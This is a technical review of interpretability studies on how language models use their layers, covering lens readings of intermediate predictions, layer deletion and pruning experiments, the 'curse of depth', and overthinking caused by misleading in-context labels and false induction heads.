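Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, examined models' predictions before they settle. They applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. They sorted each model's vocabulary into four groups by frequency. The ten most frequent tokens made up 23–25% of Wikipedia's text, the next 90 16–20%, the next 900 16–21%, and the rest 35–40%.

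In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at layer 1 were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent ranked first at about 10% of positions in the early layers, and about four times as often at the final layer. The other models showed a similar trend.

Most tokens that rank first at layer 1 are later replaced. Gupta and colleagues measured a "decision flip rate", the share of top tokens at a layer that differ from the final prediction. At layer 1 of Pythia, the rate was almost 80% for the ten most frequent tokens and close to 100% for tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Out of 100 positions, about 75 start with one of the ten most frequent tokens on top, and about 15 of those end with the same token. About 33 positions end with one of these ten tokens, so even among these predictions,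 fewer than half were in place at layer 1.

The flip rate compares each layer's prediction only with the final layer's. In the "Paris" example, layer 3 counts as unflipped even though "London" becomes the top prediction immediately afterwards, so the rate doesn't capture all the changes in between.

Gupta and colleagues call their account "Guess-then-Refine". Early layers predict frequent tokens as statistical guesses, and later layers replace them as information from the context arrives.

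### Whether the guesses belong to the model or the lens

The proposed reason for the guesses is that little context has reached the last position at layer 1, and the best guess without context is a very common token. But a tuned lens also falls back on average token probabilities when it can extract nothing useful from a hidden state, so the lens could produce the same guesses itself. Suppose "the" has an average probability of 5% and every other token has less. A lens that ignored the hidden state would rank "the" first at every position, whatever the model's first layer had computed.

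Gupta and colleagues considered whether their lens might be producing the frequent tokens. They point out that every layer's translator was trained with the same loss, yet frequent tokens dominate only in the early layers. But one would expect the same pattern from a lens that defaults to frequent tokens when a hidden state contains little information about the output, because later hidden states contain much more of it.

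They also compared each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average in the final output. The two matched closely, so on average the lens does not give frequent tokens more probability than the model does. But a lens that always ranks "the" first, giving it exactly its average probability of 5%, would pass this test perfectly. The test compares average probabilities, so it does not check the finding, which is about which token ranks first.

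Gupta and colleagues' retraining experiment is more informative. KL divergence gives frequent tokens more influence on the training of a lens, so they trained a new one in which "the" counted a thousand times less, which gave it about as much influence as a token from the group ranked 101 to 1,000. "The" was still the second most common top token in the early layers, so its high rank doesn't depend on its own weight in training. But the lens could still default to frequent tokens in general, because the experiment changed the weight of only one token and a translator is a single map that serves the whole vocabulary. The unembedding, which the lens takes from the model, could also favor common words.

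The logit lens gives the opposite result. In the early layers, most of its top tokens come from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's known failure to decode early layers, and to the tens of thousands of tokens that fall outside the top thousand. That is plausible, given the logit lens's bias, but the finding then depends on the choice of lens. If the two lenses differ in Pythia's early layers mainly by the tuned lens's constant, as they did in Claude Sonnet 4.5, much of the preference for frequent tokens could come from that constant and not from the text.

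The early readings still depend partly on the text, however. A lens that ignored the hidden state would give the same top token everywhere, but several different tokens ranked first in Pythia's early layers. The hidden state at that point certainly contains the current token. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on a lens, by training a mask over a model's weights to isolate small subnetworks that predict the next token from the current one alone. Such predictions often favor common tokens, since "the" often follows "of", but after "Barack" they would favor "Obama". Early layers could therefore produce many common top tokens without favoring them because they are common.

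*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that models encode a prior based on token frequency, but it studies the last hidden state, just before the unembedding, so it doesn't show what happens at layer 1.

Gupta and colleagues' data show that an affine map at layer 1 usually can't identify the token that the model will output. The stronger claim, that the model first predicts frequent tokens and then revises them, would need evidence that later layers respond to those early predictions. None of the tests of the lens examined this.

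### Multiple choice, facts and parts of speech

Gupta and colleagues then asked whether some predictions form earlier than others. They first used tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU, a broad exam with options A to D, and SST, in which the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative. Each prompt contained four solved examples. In roughly the first half of the layers, the valid answers rose to the top ranks together. After that, their order changed. On MMLU, the leading option kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

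A default like this can distort prediction depth. If "positive" becomes the top prediction at an early layer for every review, all reviews the model ends up calling positive will have a small prediction depth, even if the model doesn't distinguish them from negative ones until a much later layer.

To check the two phases without a lens, Gupta and colleagues used activation patching. They copied the hidden state at the last position of an SST prompt into the same layer of a run on an MMLU question. Pythia-6.9B still output a letter from A to D after a patch in the early layers, but it output "positive" or "negative" after a patch in the later layers. In three of the four models, the lens predicted fairly well where this switch would happen. The prediction failed in Llama 3 8B, where "neutral" ranked among the top tokens for SST although it wasn't an option, and a lowercase letter sometimes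 took the place of an MMLU option.

The switch came in the middle of the stack, which is causal evidence that the last position already holds the set of possible answers by then. Only the switch's location is informative, because a patch at the last layer replaces the output completely and so guarantees a switch by that point. The experiment doesn't show when the model selects one of the answers, since each patch replaced the set and the selection together.

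In the second case study, Gupta and colleagues examined facts with answers of one to three tokens, such as "New York City", and recorded the first layer at which each token of a correct answer reached a given rank. On average, one-token answers first ranked top around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B, while the first token of a longer answer did so around layer 25 in both models. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The pattern was similar for the last layer at which a token crossed a given rank, so the result does not depend on measuring the first crossing.

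Gupta and colleagues conclude that the start of a multi-token answer requires the most computation. Another explanation for why later tokens emerge at earlier layers is that they are easy to predict from the text alone. For example, "City" is likely to follow "New York" whatever the question. The short and long answers being compared also concern different facts. When the models gave wrong answers, later tokens still tended to emerge at earlier layers, but multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than one-token answers.

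In ordinary text, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. Prepositions and punctuation also reached it early. But most of these early tokens are very frequent, so the earlier problem of the lens favoring frequent tokens applies here too. For example, a lens that always predicted "the" would rank it first from layer 1 wherever it was the model's final prediction, and would never rank a noun first.

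The early-exit check does not remove this problem, because it used the same tuned lens. Gupta and colleagues decoded intermediate layers and counted how often the top token matched the final prediction. At layer 10, a match was almost twice as likely for function words and punctuation as for content words. Whatever the reason, stopping at that layer would preserve a larger share of function words than content words.

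### Settling late and learning late

If prediction depth measures difficulty, it should agree with other measures of difficulty. Belrose and colleagues compared it with the iteration learned, the earliest training step from which a model's top answer to an example no longer changes. This applies the same idea to training time instead of layers. They used 143 training checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find the iteration learned, and applied the tuned lens to the last checkpoint to find the prediction depth.

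Examples that the model learned late in training also tended to settle at later layers. The rank correlation was positive on all eleven multiple-choice tasks, ranging from 0.16 on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, to 0.66 on PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. With the logit lens, the correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.62 and were lower on eight of the eleven tasks. The relationship is therefore fairly consistent, but on some tasks prediction depth is only weakly related to when the model learned an example.

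"Learned" here means only that the answer stopped changing. On LogiQA, a logical reasoning test, the final model was right only 21.4% of the time, yet the correlation was still 0.50. Default answers could explain part of this correlation. If a model tends to choose the same option whenever it can't work out the answer, those examples may stabilize early in training and settle at an early layer even though they aren't easy.

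### Whether harder problems use more layers

Several studies have tested whether models use more layers for harder problems, with conflicting results. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) scored each layer of Llama 3.1 models by how much skipping it disturbed the computation for later tokens. The high-scoring layers were no deeper for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more reasoning steps.

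Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared twelve models from the Qwen2.5 family and reasoning models derived from it on everyday sentence completion, grade-school mathematics and competition mathematics. One of their measures was the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final output fell below half its maximum. In the 7B instruction-tuned model, which has 28 layers, this was layer 25 on all three tasks. In the smallest reasoning model, it was layers 20, 1 and 24. They acknowledge that their lens measures are somewhat unstable.

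Both studies mostly average over the tokens of an answer, which could hide differences between tokens. In one response from GPT-OSS-120B, Chen and colleagues found that predictions for words such as "and" and "is" came close to the final distribution in fairly early layers. Predictions for tokens that followed "+" or "=", and for the answer "13", came close only in much later layers. An average over a whole solution mixes a few of these late-settling tokens with many routine ones.

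Chen and colleagues also found that responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate. The average correlation was 0.69 over 32 combinations of model and benchmark, although each correlation was calculated from only five group averages. Models get hard problems wrong more often, so if difficulty alone caused late settling, the correlation should be negative. The result is therefore not evidence that harder problems use more layers.

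*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a more controlled test. Its prompts are short family stories that stop just before the name of a relation. In one, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to predict "daughter" as her relation to Michael. This example requires two steps, or hops, and others require up to ten. Every answer is a single token, so the model has to compute it in one pass through its layers.

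In most of the smaller models, logit lens accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length. In several larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for the easier stories. This is some evidence that some models need more layers for harder stories. But the stories also got longer with each hop, so the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate.

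Curth and colleagues also used patching to follow the information from one word. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position. If d is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of its new one, then

recovery = (d after patching − d with the change) / (d originally − d with the change)

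with negative values set to zero. If d was 4 originally, −2 after the change and 1 after patching, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5. Recovery at the changed word falls once other positions have taken up its information, and recovery at the last position rises as the information arrives there.

In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at earlier layers. It also began to reach the last position earlier in stories about siblings only, but not in stories with more varied relations. The pretrained models thus seem to handle longer stories partly by starting to combine information sooner, which measuring prediction depth at the last position cannot reveal. Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed such differences because they defined difficulty more loosely and averaged over many tokens.

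The effect was clearer after training on the task. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models either with LoRA, which here trained only small additions to the attention weights, or by updating every weight. Both kinds of model used more layers to combine information in longer stories, but correct answers appeared in the lens at later layers for harder stories only in the fully fine-tuned models. Those models also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. The LoRA models handled these lengths well. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models may have learned to use all their layers on the training stories, which would leave none spare for longer ones.

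## What removing layers shows about where predictions are decided

A lens reads a hidden state without changing the computation. Researchers can also change the computation by deleting a layer, skipping it at some positions or swapping it with its neighbor, and measure how the output changes. If the model gives the same answers without a layer, it didn't need that layer for those answers. A lens can't show this, because the model may still need later layers to output an answer that the lens decodes at layer 20.

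### What a deletion changes

To delete layer l, one passes on the hidden state that the layer received:

h̄(l+1) = h(l)

The bar marks the altered run. Every later layer now works on a different input, so the last hidden state changes in two ways:

h(L) − h̄(L) = F(h(l)) + Σ [F(h(j)) − F(h̄(j))]

where the sum runs over the layers after l. The first term is what the deleted layer added directly, and the sum is the change in what later layers add. Suppose layer 20 normally raises the logit of "trumpet" by 2, and in its absence layer 25 raises that logit by 1.5 more than usual. Ignoring normalization, the logit falls by only 0.5. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it can hide a layer's contribution. A deletion can also exaggerate that contribution, by giving later layers an input unlike anything they met in training.

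Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped neighboring layers. They report that the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions without retraining, although the damage depended heavily on the layer. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged predictions in every model, leaving probability spread thinly over many tokens. In some models, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect.

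Removing a layer can damage predictions even if they aren't decided there, as the first layer illustrates. Few predictions are in place at layer 1, even when measured with the tuned lens. Lad and colleagues treat this layer as an extension of the embedding that the rest of the network needs to make proper use of the current token.

The 72–95% figure still means that deleting one layer changes 5 to 28 of every 100 top tokens. If each token had an independent 95% chance of staying the same, a 20-token passage would be unchanged only 36% of the time.

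### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine these results with lens readings, probes and an analysis of neurons to propose that models work in four stages. In the first, detokenization, attention joins the pieces of a word or name. Attention heads in early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one head in Pythia 2.8B moves information from the earlier pieces of a split word to its last piece.

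In the second stage, feature engineering, the model computes properties such as the sense of an ambiguous word. Probes that classified whether a word like "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences were most accurate in the middle layers, where the entropy of logit lens readings was still high. The hidden states thus encoded the word's meaning before the prediction narrowed.

The entropy of the next-token prediction falls steadily from about the middle layer onward. Lad and colleagues call this prediction ensembling and link it to "prediction neurons". Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on each token's logit. For a prediction neuron, most of these effects are close to zero and a few are large and positive. Suppression neurons have a few large negative effects instead. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the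 layers, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers.

The last stage is residual sharpening, in which the model removes leftover features and lowers the probability of unlikely tokens, concentrating the distribution. To test this, Lad and colleagues repeated layers instead of deleting them, running each layer in a block of five twice in a row. Repeating blocks in the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction. Repeating layers 80–90% of the way through the model also improved benchmark scores.

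This is causal evidence that late layers can raise confidence, but it doesn't show how. Suppressing particular wrong tokens would lower the entropy, and so would multiplying all the logits by 1.5, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Entropy neurons in the final layer have an effect close to this kind of scaling. The counts of suppression neurons come from the model's weights, so they show what those neurons could do to the logits, not how often they do it. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that stages can overlap within a layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

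### Pruning up to half of the layers

In 2024, two groups removed many layers at once, partly to make models cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tested seven models from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. To decide which n consecutive layers to remove, they calculated the angular distance across every possible block:

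d = (1/π) arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) )

The distance is 0 if the hidden state points in the same direction before and after the block, and 0.5 if the two directions are at right angles. The researchers averaged this distance over many texts, removed the block with the smallest average, and connected the layers on either side. They then "healed" the model with brief fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

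Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came after removing 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. The largest Llama 2 model could therefore lose about 40 of its 80 layers before the drop.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, scored each layer separately with a measure they call Block Influence:

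BI = 1 − average cosine similarity between the layer's input and output

The researchers deleted the layers with the lowest scores, wherever they were in the stack, and did not retrain the model in the main experiments. After Llama 2 7B lost 9 of its 32 layers, its MMLU score fell only from 45.39 to 43.96, but its score on XSum, a summarization test, fell from 19.40 to 0.67. The 13B model's XSum score fell much less, from 23.45 to 17.59, after it lost about a quarter of its parameters.

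A multiple-choice test can miss much of the damage done by removing layers, because when it is scored by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, the right letter only has to beat the other three. Suppose the full model gives the right letter a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.10 each, while the pruned model gives the right letter 0.10 and the others 0.08 each, with the rest going to tokens that aren't options. Both models are scored as correct, although the loss on the right letter has risen from 0.5 to 3.3 bits.

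Men and colleagues removed 9 of the 32 layers from a version of Llama 2 7B with compressed weights. MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 43.17% to 43.35%, but perplexity rose from 8.03 to 40.78. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next tokens, so that mean fell from about 1/8 to about 1/41.

Accuracy can also collapse while loss rises only slowly and smoothly, as happened with MMLU accuracy and the loss on ordinary text in the healed models of Gromov and colleagues. They call this a "miscalibration" between measures of performance, which is different from a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Loss and perplexity can't replace calibration error either, because they rise both when a model gets more tokens wrong and when it becomes less sure of the ones it gets right.

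### What retraining can restore

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, which deletes the deepest layers except the very last one. Without healing, the accuracy of Llama 2 70B quickly fell to near chance. After healing, the model was almost as accurate as when the deleted block was chosen by angular distance. The deleted layers therefore contributed something to the original model's answers, but a small amount of training was enough to replace it.

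Gromov and colleagues conclude that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. This is plausible because healing used only 328 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the more than two trillion on which Llama 2 was trained. Representational drift would produce such a mismatch, and the remaining layers can learn to correct for it, much as a tuned lens does.

However, healing can do more than translate, because the layers it changes then compute something new on every input. A healed model's accuracy is therefore evidence that the remaining layers can be trained to reach the answer, not that the original model had reached it before the deleted layers ran.

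Retraining also has limits. When Men and colleagues replaced the removed layers of Llama 2 7B with small MLPs and retrained the model, its XSum score recovered from 0.67 to only 4.89.

### The exceptional last layer

Both pruning studies found that the last layer behaves differently from those just before it. In Gromov and colleagues' models, blocks that included it usually had the largest angular distances, or close to the largest. Men and colleagues deleted parts of the last layer of Llama 2 7B and measured perplexity on samples from books:

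| Deleted from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention | 7.65 |
| MLP | 12.35 |
| The whole layer | 13.37 |

Nearly all of the damage from removing the last layer comes from losing its MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP, together with the unembedding, works as part of the classifier that chooses the token. The finding that deep layers can be removed applies to layers between the middle and the end, and a model that keeps its last MLP keeps an important influence on its final probabilities.

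### What late layers do in newer models

Csordás and colleagues examined what the second half of a model does, as well as whether it can be removed. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems. The length of each layer's update relative to the hidden state dropped sharply around the middle layers, then grew again in the last few. Updates in much of the first half tended to point against the existing hidden state, which suggests erasing, while those in the second half tended to strengthen it.

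Next, they skipped one layer at a time and measured the relative change in each later layer's update:

change = ‖F(h(j)) − F(h̄(j))‖ / ‖F(h(j))‖

Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but changed the output probabilities about as much. For most layers in the second half, skipping the layer only up to a certain position in the text made hardly any difference at the positions after it.

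Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the layers gathers information that later layers and positions reuse, while the second half refines the prediction for the current token. Logit lens readings fit this account, because they began to approach the final distribution at about the same depth. But this refinement can be essential, since skipping a later layer changes the final probabilities as much as skipping an earlier one, which wouldn't happen if they were fixed by the middle of the stack. The measure of output change doesn't distinguish a change in the top token from a change in its probability, so it can't show how often the second half chooses the token.

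To test whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation, researchers trained linear maps from the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, suggesting that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. Hu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes underused their depth, including models trained for reasoning.

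The pattern extends beyond text. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 protein language models, which are trained on sequences of amino acids. Some of these models fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next one. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on the computation at other positions, except in ESM3, where the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. Siji and colleagues interpret tuned lens readings for the ESM2 family as showing that late layers mainly refine confidence. However, in the larger ESM2 models, agreement with the final top prediction rose most in the last layers, so a fair number of top predictions were still changing there.

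### The curse of depth

Pre-normalization offers an explanation for the small effect of deep layers, because the hidden state keeps growing while each layer's update stays roughly the same size. As a simple model, suppose that every update has length 1 and is at right angles to the hidden state. After l updates, the hidden state has length √l, and its cosine similarity with the next hidden state is

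√l / √(l+1)

If every layer adds an update of the same size, orthogonal to the earlier ones, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output is 0.71 after one update and 0.99 after eighty. Men and colleagues derive a similar trend for models with random weights, so Block Influence, which is one minus this similarity, falls with depth even before training.

In this simple model, though, the eightieth update is as long as the first and makes up an equally large part of the final vector. A layer with low Block Influence can therefore still have a substantial direct effect on the logits. A deep layer does lose the power to change the input of the layers after it. Block Influence is still useful in practice. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares it with a measure based on how hidden states accumulate over the whole model, and reports that Block Influence was better at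 picking layers to skip.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that growth in the variance of the hidden state weakens deep layers during training. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Near the exponential limit, deep layers return their input almost unchanged.

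Sun and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen3, DeepSeek and Llama 2 models, all of which use pre-normalization, and found that many layers after the 18th could be removed with little effect on MMLU. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes the stream itself, deep layers mattered most. BERT differs from the others in many ways, so a more convincing comparison comes from two small models, each with 130 million parameters, that they trained with only the normalization changed. Most layers after the first could be removed from the pre-normalized model, while in the other, early layers could be removed but deep ones could not.

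The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer l by 1/√l. In the small model, this cut the variance at the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25, and removing deep layers did more damage than it did without the scaling. In a model with a billion parameters, the scaling lowered perplexity from 17.02 to 15.71.

Later experiments support the link between high variance and less effective layers more than they support LayerNorm Scaling as a fix. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that as models of the same width got deeper, variance at the last layer rose and layers became less effective. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that ordinary pre-normalized models stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.

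Normalization may not be the only reason deep layers can be removed. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads that mostly attend to the marker at the start of the text. These heads are concentrated in deep layers, and removing them left accuracy close to the original.

### Reasoning and long answers

Gromov and colleagues suspected that deep layers matter either for complicated computations or for answers that require many tokens. Any amount of pruning made Llama 2 70B worse at grade-school mathematics and at HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. On a version of MMLU in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, accuracy stayed flat for a while as layers were removed, as it did on the ordinary version. The researchers took these results as initial evidence that deep layers matter for complicated computations.

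The HellaSwag result shows that pruning can hurt performance even when the model generates no text. The MMLU result is weaker evidence about long answers. Writing out its reasoning lowered the unpruned model's score from about 69% to 43%, so this test may be a poor guide to tasks where a model depends on its reasoning.

More recent work on such tasks is less favorable to pruning. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even a few layers can destroy a model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning while leaving its scores on knowledge tests stable. The pruned models got stuck in loops, and their solutions were less varied and contained less self-reflection. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning restored little of the lost ability.

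During generation, a late layer that changes the chosen token also changes the text that the model reads next, which affects all later computation. Men and colleagues likewise suggest that accumulated errors explain why pruning damages generated text more than multiple-choice answers. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers barely affect later positions, but they ran the same fixed text through the model with and without a layer, so removing a layer could not change the text.

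How a model is evaluated affects which layers seem important. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from models in several families and tested them on several tasks. Shallow layers mattered most when the evaluation compared the likelihoods of given answers, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text.

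### Removable layers and decided answers

In lens readings of most of the models that Hu examined, predictions for most tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, yet the Llama 2 models kept most of their MMLU accuracy after nearly half their layers were removed. These were different models, but both results could hold for the same one, because prediction depth depends on the top token in the whole vocabulary, while an MMLU score depends on how the model ranks the four answer letters. The pruned models also kept their last layer, and most of their accuracy figures were measured after retraining.

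Because of redundancy, a layer can also be removable even if the prediction wasn't decided before it. Suppose layers 50 and 60 each add enough evidence to put "trumpet" first. The answer changes only if both are deleted, even though it wasn't decided before layer 50. We would expect the abrupt drops in accuracy that Gromov and colleagues found if some of the removed layers could substitute for one another, but other kinds of damage could produce the same curve.

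An average score also combines the answers that pruning makes wrong with those it corrects. When Men and colleagues pruned Llama 2 7B, its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, rose from 71.62 to 74.71. The pruned model must therefore have correctly answered some questions that the full model got wrong, which means the deleted layers had contributed to those errors. Other researchers have looked for such cases directly by zeroing late layers on misleading prompts.

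## Correct intermediate predictions that later layers override

Overthinking occurs when an intermediate prediction is more accurate than the final one. Suppose a prompt lists several film reviews with swapped labels, with "Negative" after every favorable review and "Positive" after every hostile one, and ends with a new, hostile review. At layer 16, a lens might rank "Negative" first, which is correct, while the model outputs "Positive", in line with the examples. The term "overthinking" comes from a 2018 paper on image classifiers by Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, who found that stopping a network early could avoid some of its mistakes.

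### Prompts with wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, tested 11 language models for overthinking. The models ranged from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to GPT-NeoX with 20 billion, and three were instruction-tuned. The 14 datasets included tests of sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, entailment and news topics. Each prompt contained up to 40 solved examples, followed by a new text to classify.

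In the main condition, every example of a class in the prompt had the same wrong label. With four news topics, for instance, all the world news might be labeled "Sports" and all the sports news "Business". Of the two milder conditions, one had wrong labels on only half of the examples, and the other had a random label on every example.

The researchers scored the answers with calibrated accuracy, which is unrelated to calibration error. Models often favor one label regardless of the text, so on tasks with two labels, a prediction counts as correct if the right label gets more than its median probability over the dataset. If "Positive" has a median of 0.8, a review that gets 0.7 is classified as negative. This also helps with lens bias, because a lens that inflates the probability of "Positive" on every text raises the median too.

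With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 28 points compared with correct ones. Random labels lowered it by 15 points and half-wrong labels by 12. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the particular wrong label suggested by the examples about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, so its errors were not simply random.

### The critical layer

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to measure accuracy at every layer. In the early layers, prompts with correct and wrong labels gave similar accuracy. The two then diverged, with accuracy tending to rise with correct labels and fall with wrong ones. They call this point the critical layer and define it as the first layer where the gap reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it came at layer 13 or 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32, it came between layers 13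 and 17.

With wrong labels, the prediction read from layer 16 of GPT-J was more accurate than the full model's on all but one dataset. In Llama 2 7B, the prediction read from layer 19 was more accurate than the full model's on all 14 datasets.

To find out which late components override correct predictions, the researchers zeroed the outputs of the late attention heads, the late MLPs, or both. "Late" meant after layer 16 in GPT-J, after layer 30 of 48 in GPT2-XL, and after layer 32 of 44 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets, in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

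| Model | Labels | Full model | No late layers | No late attention | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | wrong | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J | correct | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | wrong | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL | correct | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | wrong | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | correct | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

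Zeroing all the late layers is the same as reading the last remaining layer with the logit lens, so that column adds no independent evidence. Zeroing only the late attention heads does add evidence, because the late MLPs keep running. In GPT-J, this recovered almost all of the gain from zeroing the late layers entirely, while zeroing only the MLPs recovered almost none of it. The harm from GPT-J's late layers therefore comes mainly from information that attention brings in from earlier positions, where the wrong labels are.

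The average gains for the other two models were much smaller. GPT-NeoX gained 0.9 points without its late layers, which is within one standard error, and lost slightly when only the attention heads were removed. GPT2-XL gained 2.7 points. The effect looks more consistent when counted by task, since stopping GPT-NeoX at layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 tasks, two of them toy tasks. But the model has 44 layers, and picking a favorable one could account for part of a small advantage.

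The wording of the prompt also matters. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 formats for SST-2, a set of film reviews. With wrong labels, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of them. Four didn't show this pattern, and one gave poor results even with correct labels.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens works badly. They show results for SICK, a test with three possible answers about whether one sentence follows from another. With wrong labels, accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and dropped to chance, about 0.33, by the last one. Overthinking therefore appears with the tuned lens as well as the logit lens, but even the best layer was right less than half the time.

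### False induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Miles Davis" appeared earlier in a text and "Miles" has just appeared again, the head attends to the earlier "Davis" and makes it more likely as the next token. Halawi and colleagues suspected that similar heads, which they call false induction heads, copy wrong labels. Such a head would attend to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text and raise their probability.

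To find them, they used a toy task in which a model sorts words into vegetables, sports and animals. With wrong labels, "tomato" and "garlic" might both be followed by "sport". When the model reaches a new word, such as "beet", each attention head gets a score:

score = (attention to labels of same-class examples) − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels after other vegetables and 0.1 in total on the labels after sports and animals scores 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels of a balanced prompt scores 0, because the other two classes together get twice as much attention and the formula halves it.

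The scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers. The researchers took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, and set their outputs to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by an average of 38.9%, while accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers chose which heads to remove using only the toy task, so they could not have picked heads that happened to suit the real datasets.

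In the milder conditions, removing the same five heads reduced the gap by 15% when half the labels were wrong and by 31% when the labels were random. Removing randomly chosen heads widened the gap in both conditions.

Halawi and colleagues also applied the logit lens to each head's output separately. On average, the five heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the correct one, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five heads. The sign of this difference is more informative than its size, because the lens normalizes the head's output, which inflates a small vector. The 6.5 is therefore not the amount a head adds to the model's logits.

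Removing the five heads left about three fifths of the gap. Other heads probably contribute, since removing up to 75 of them further improved performance on the toy task. The researchers also warn that zeroing a head may do unrelated damage and suggest replacing its output with its average instead.

### Whether the model "knows" the right answer

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model given misleading examples knows the right answer but says the wrong one. The argument has four premises:

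1. Without misleading examples, the model often classifies such texts correctly.
2. With misleading examples, its intermediate hidden states still favor the correct label.
3. That preference belongs to the model and is not produced by the lens.
4. Later components replace the correct label with one copied from the examples.

Removing the heads gives good evidence for the last premise, at least in GPT-J. The claim about intermediate states is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-J's accuracy at layer 16 was already only 47.7% with wrong labels, compared with 64.0% with correct ones. The misleading examples had therefore caused 16 points of the eventual 28-point drop before the late layers ran.

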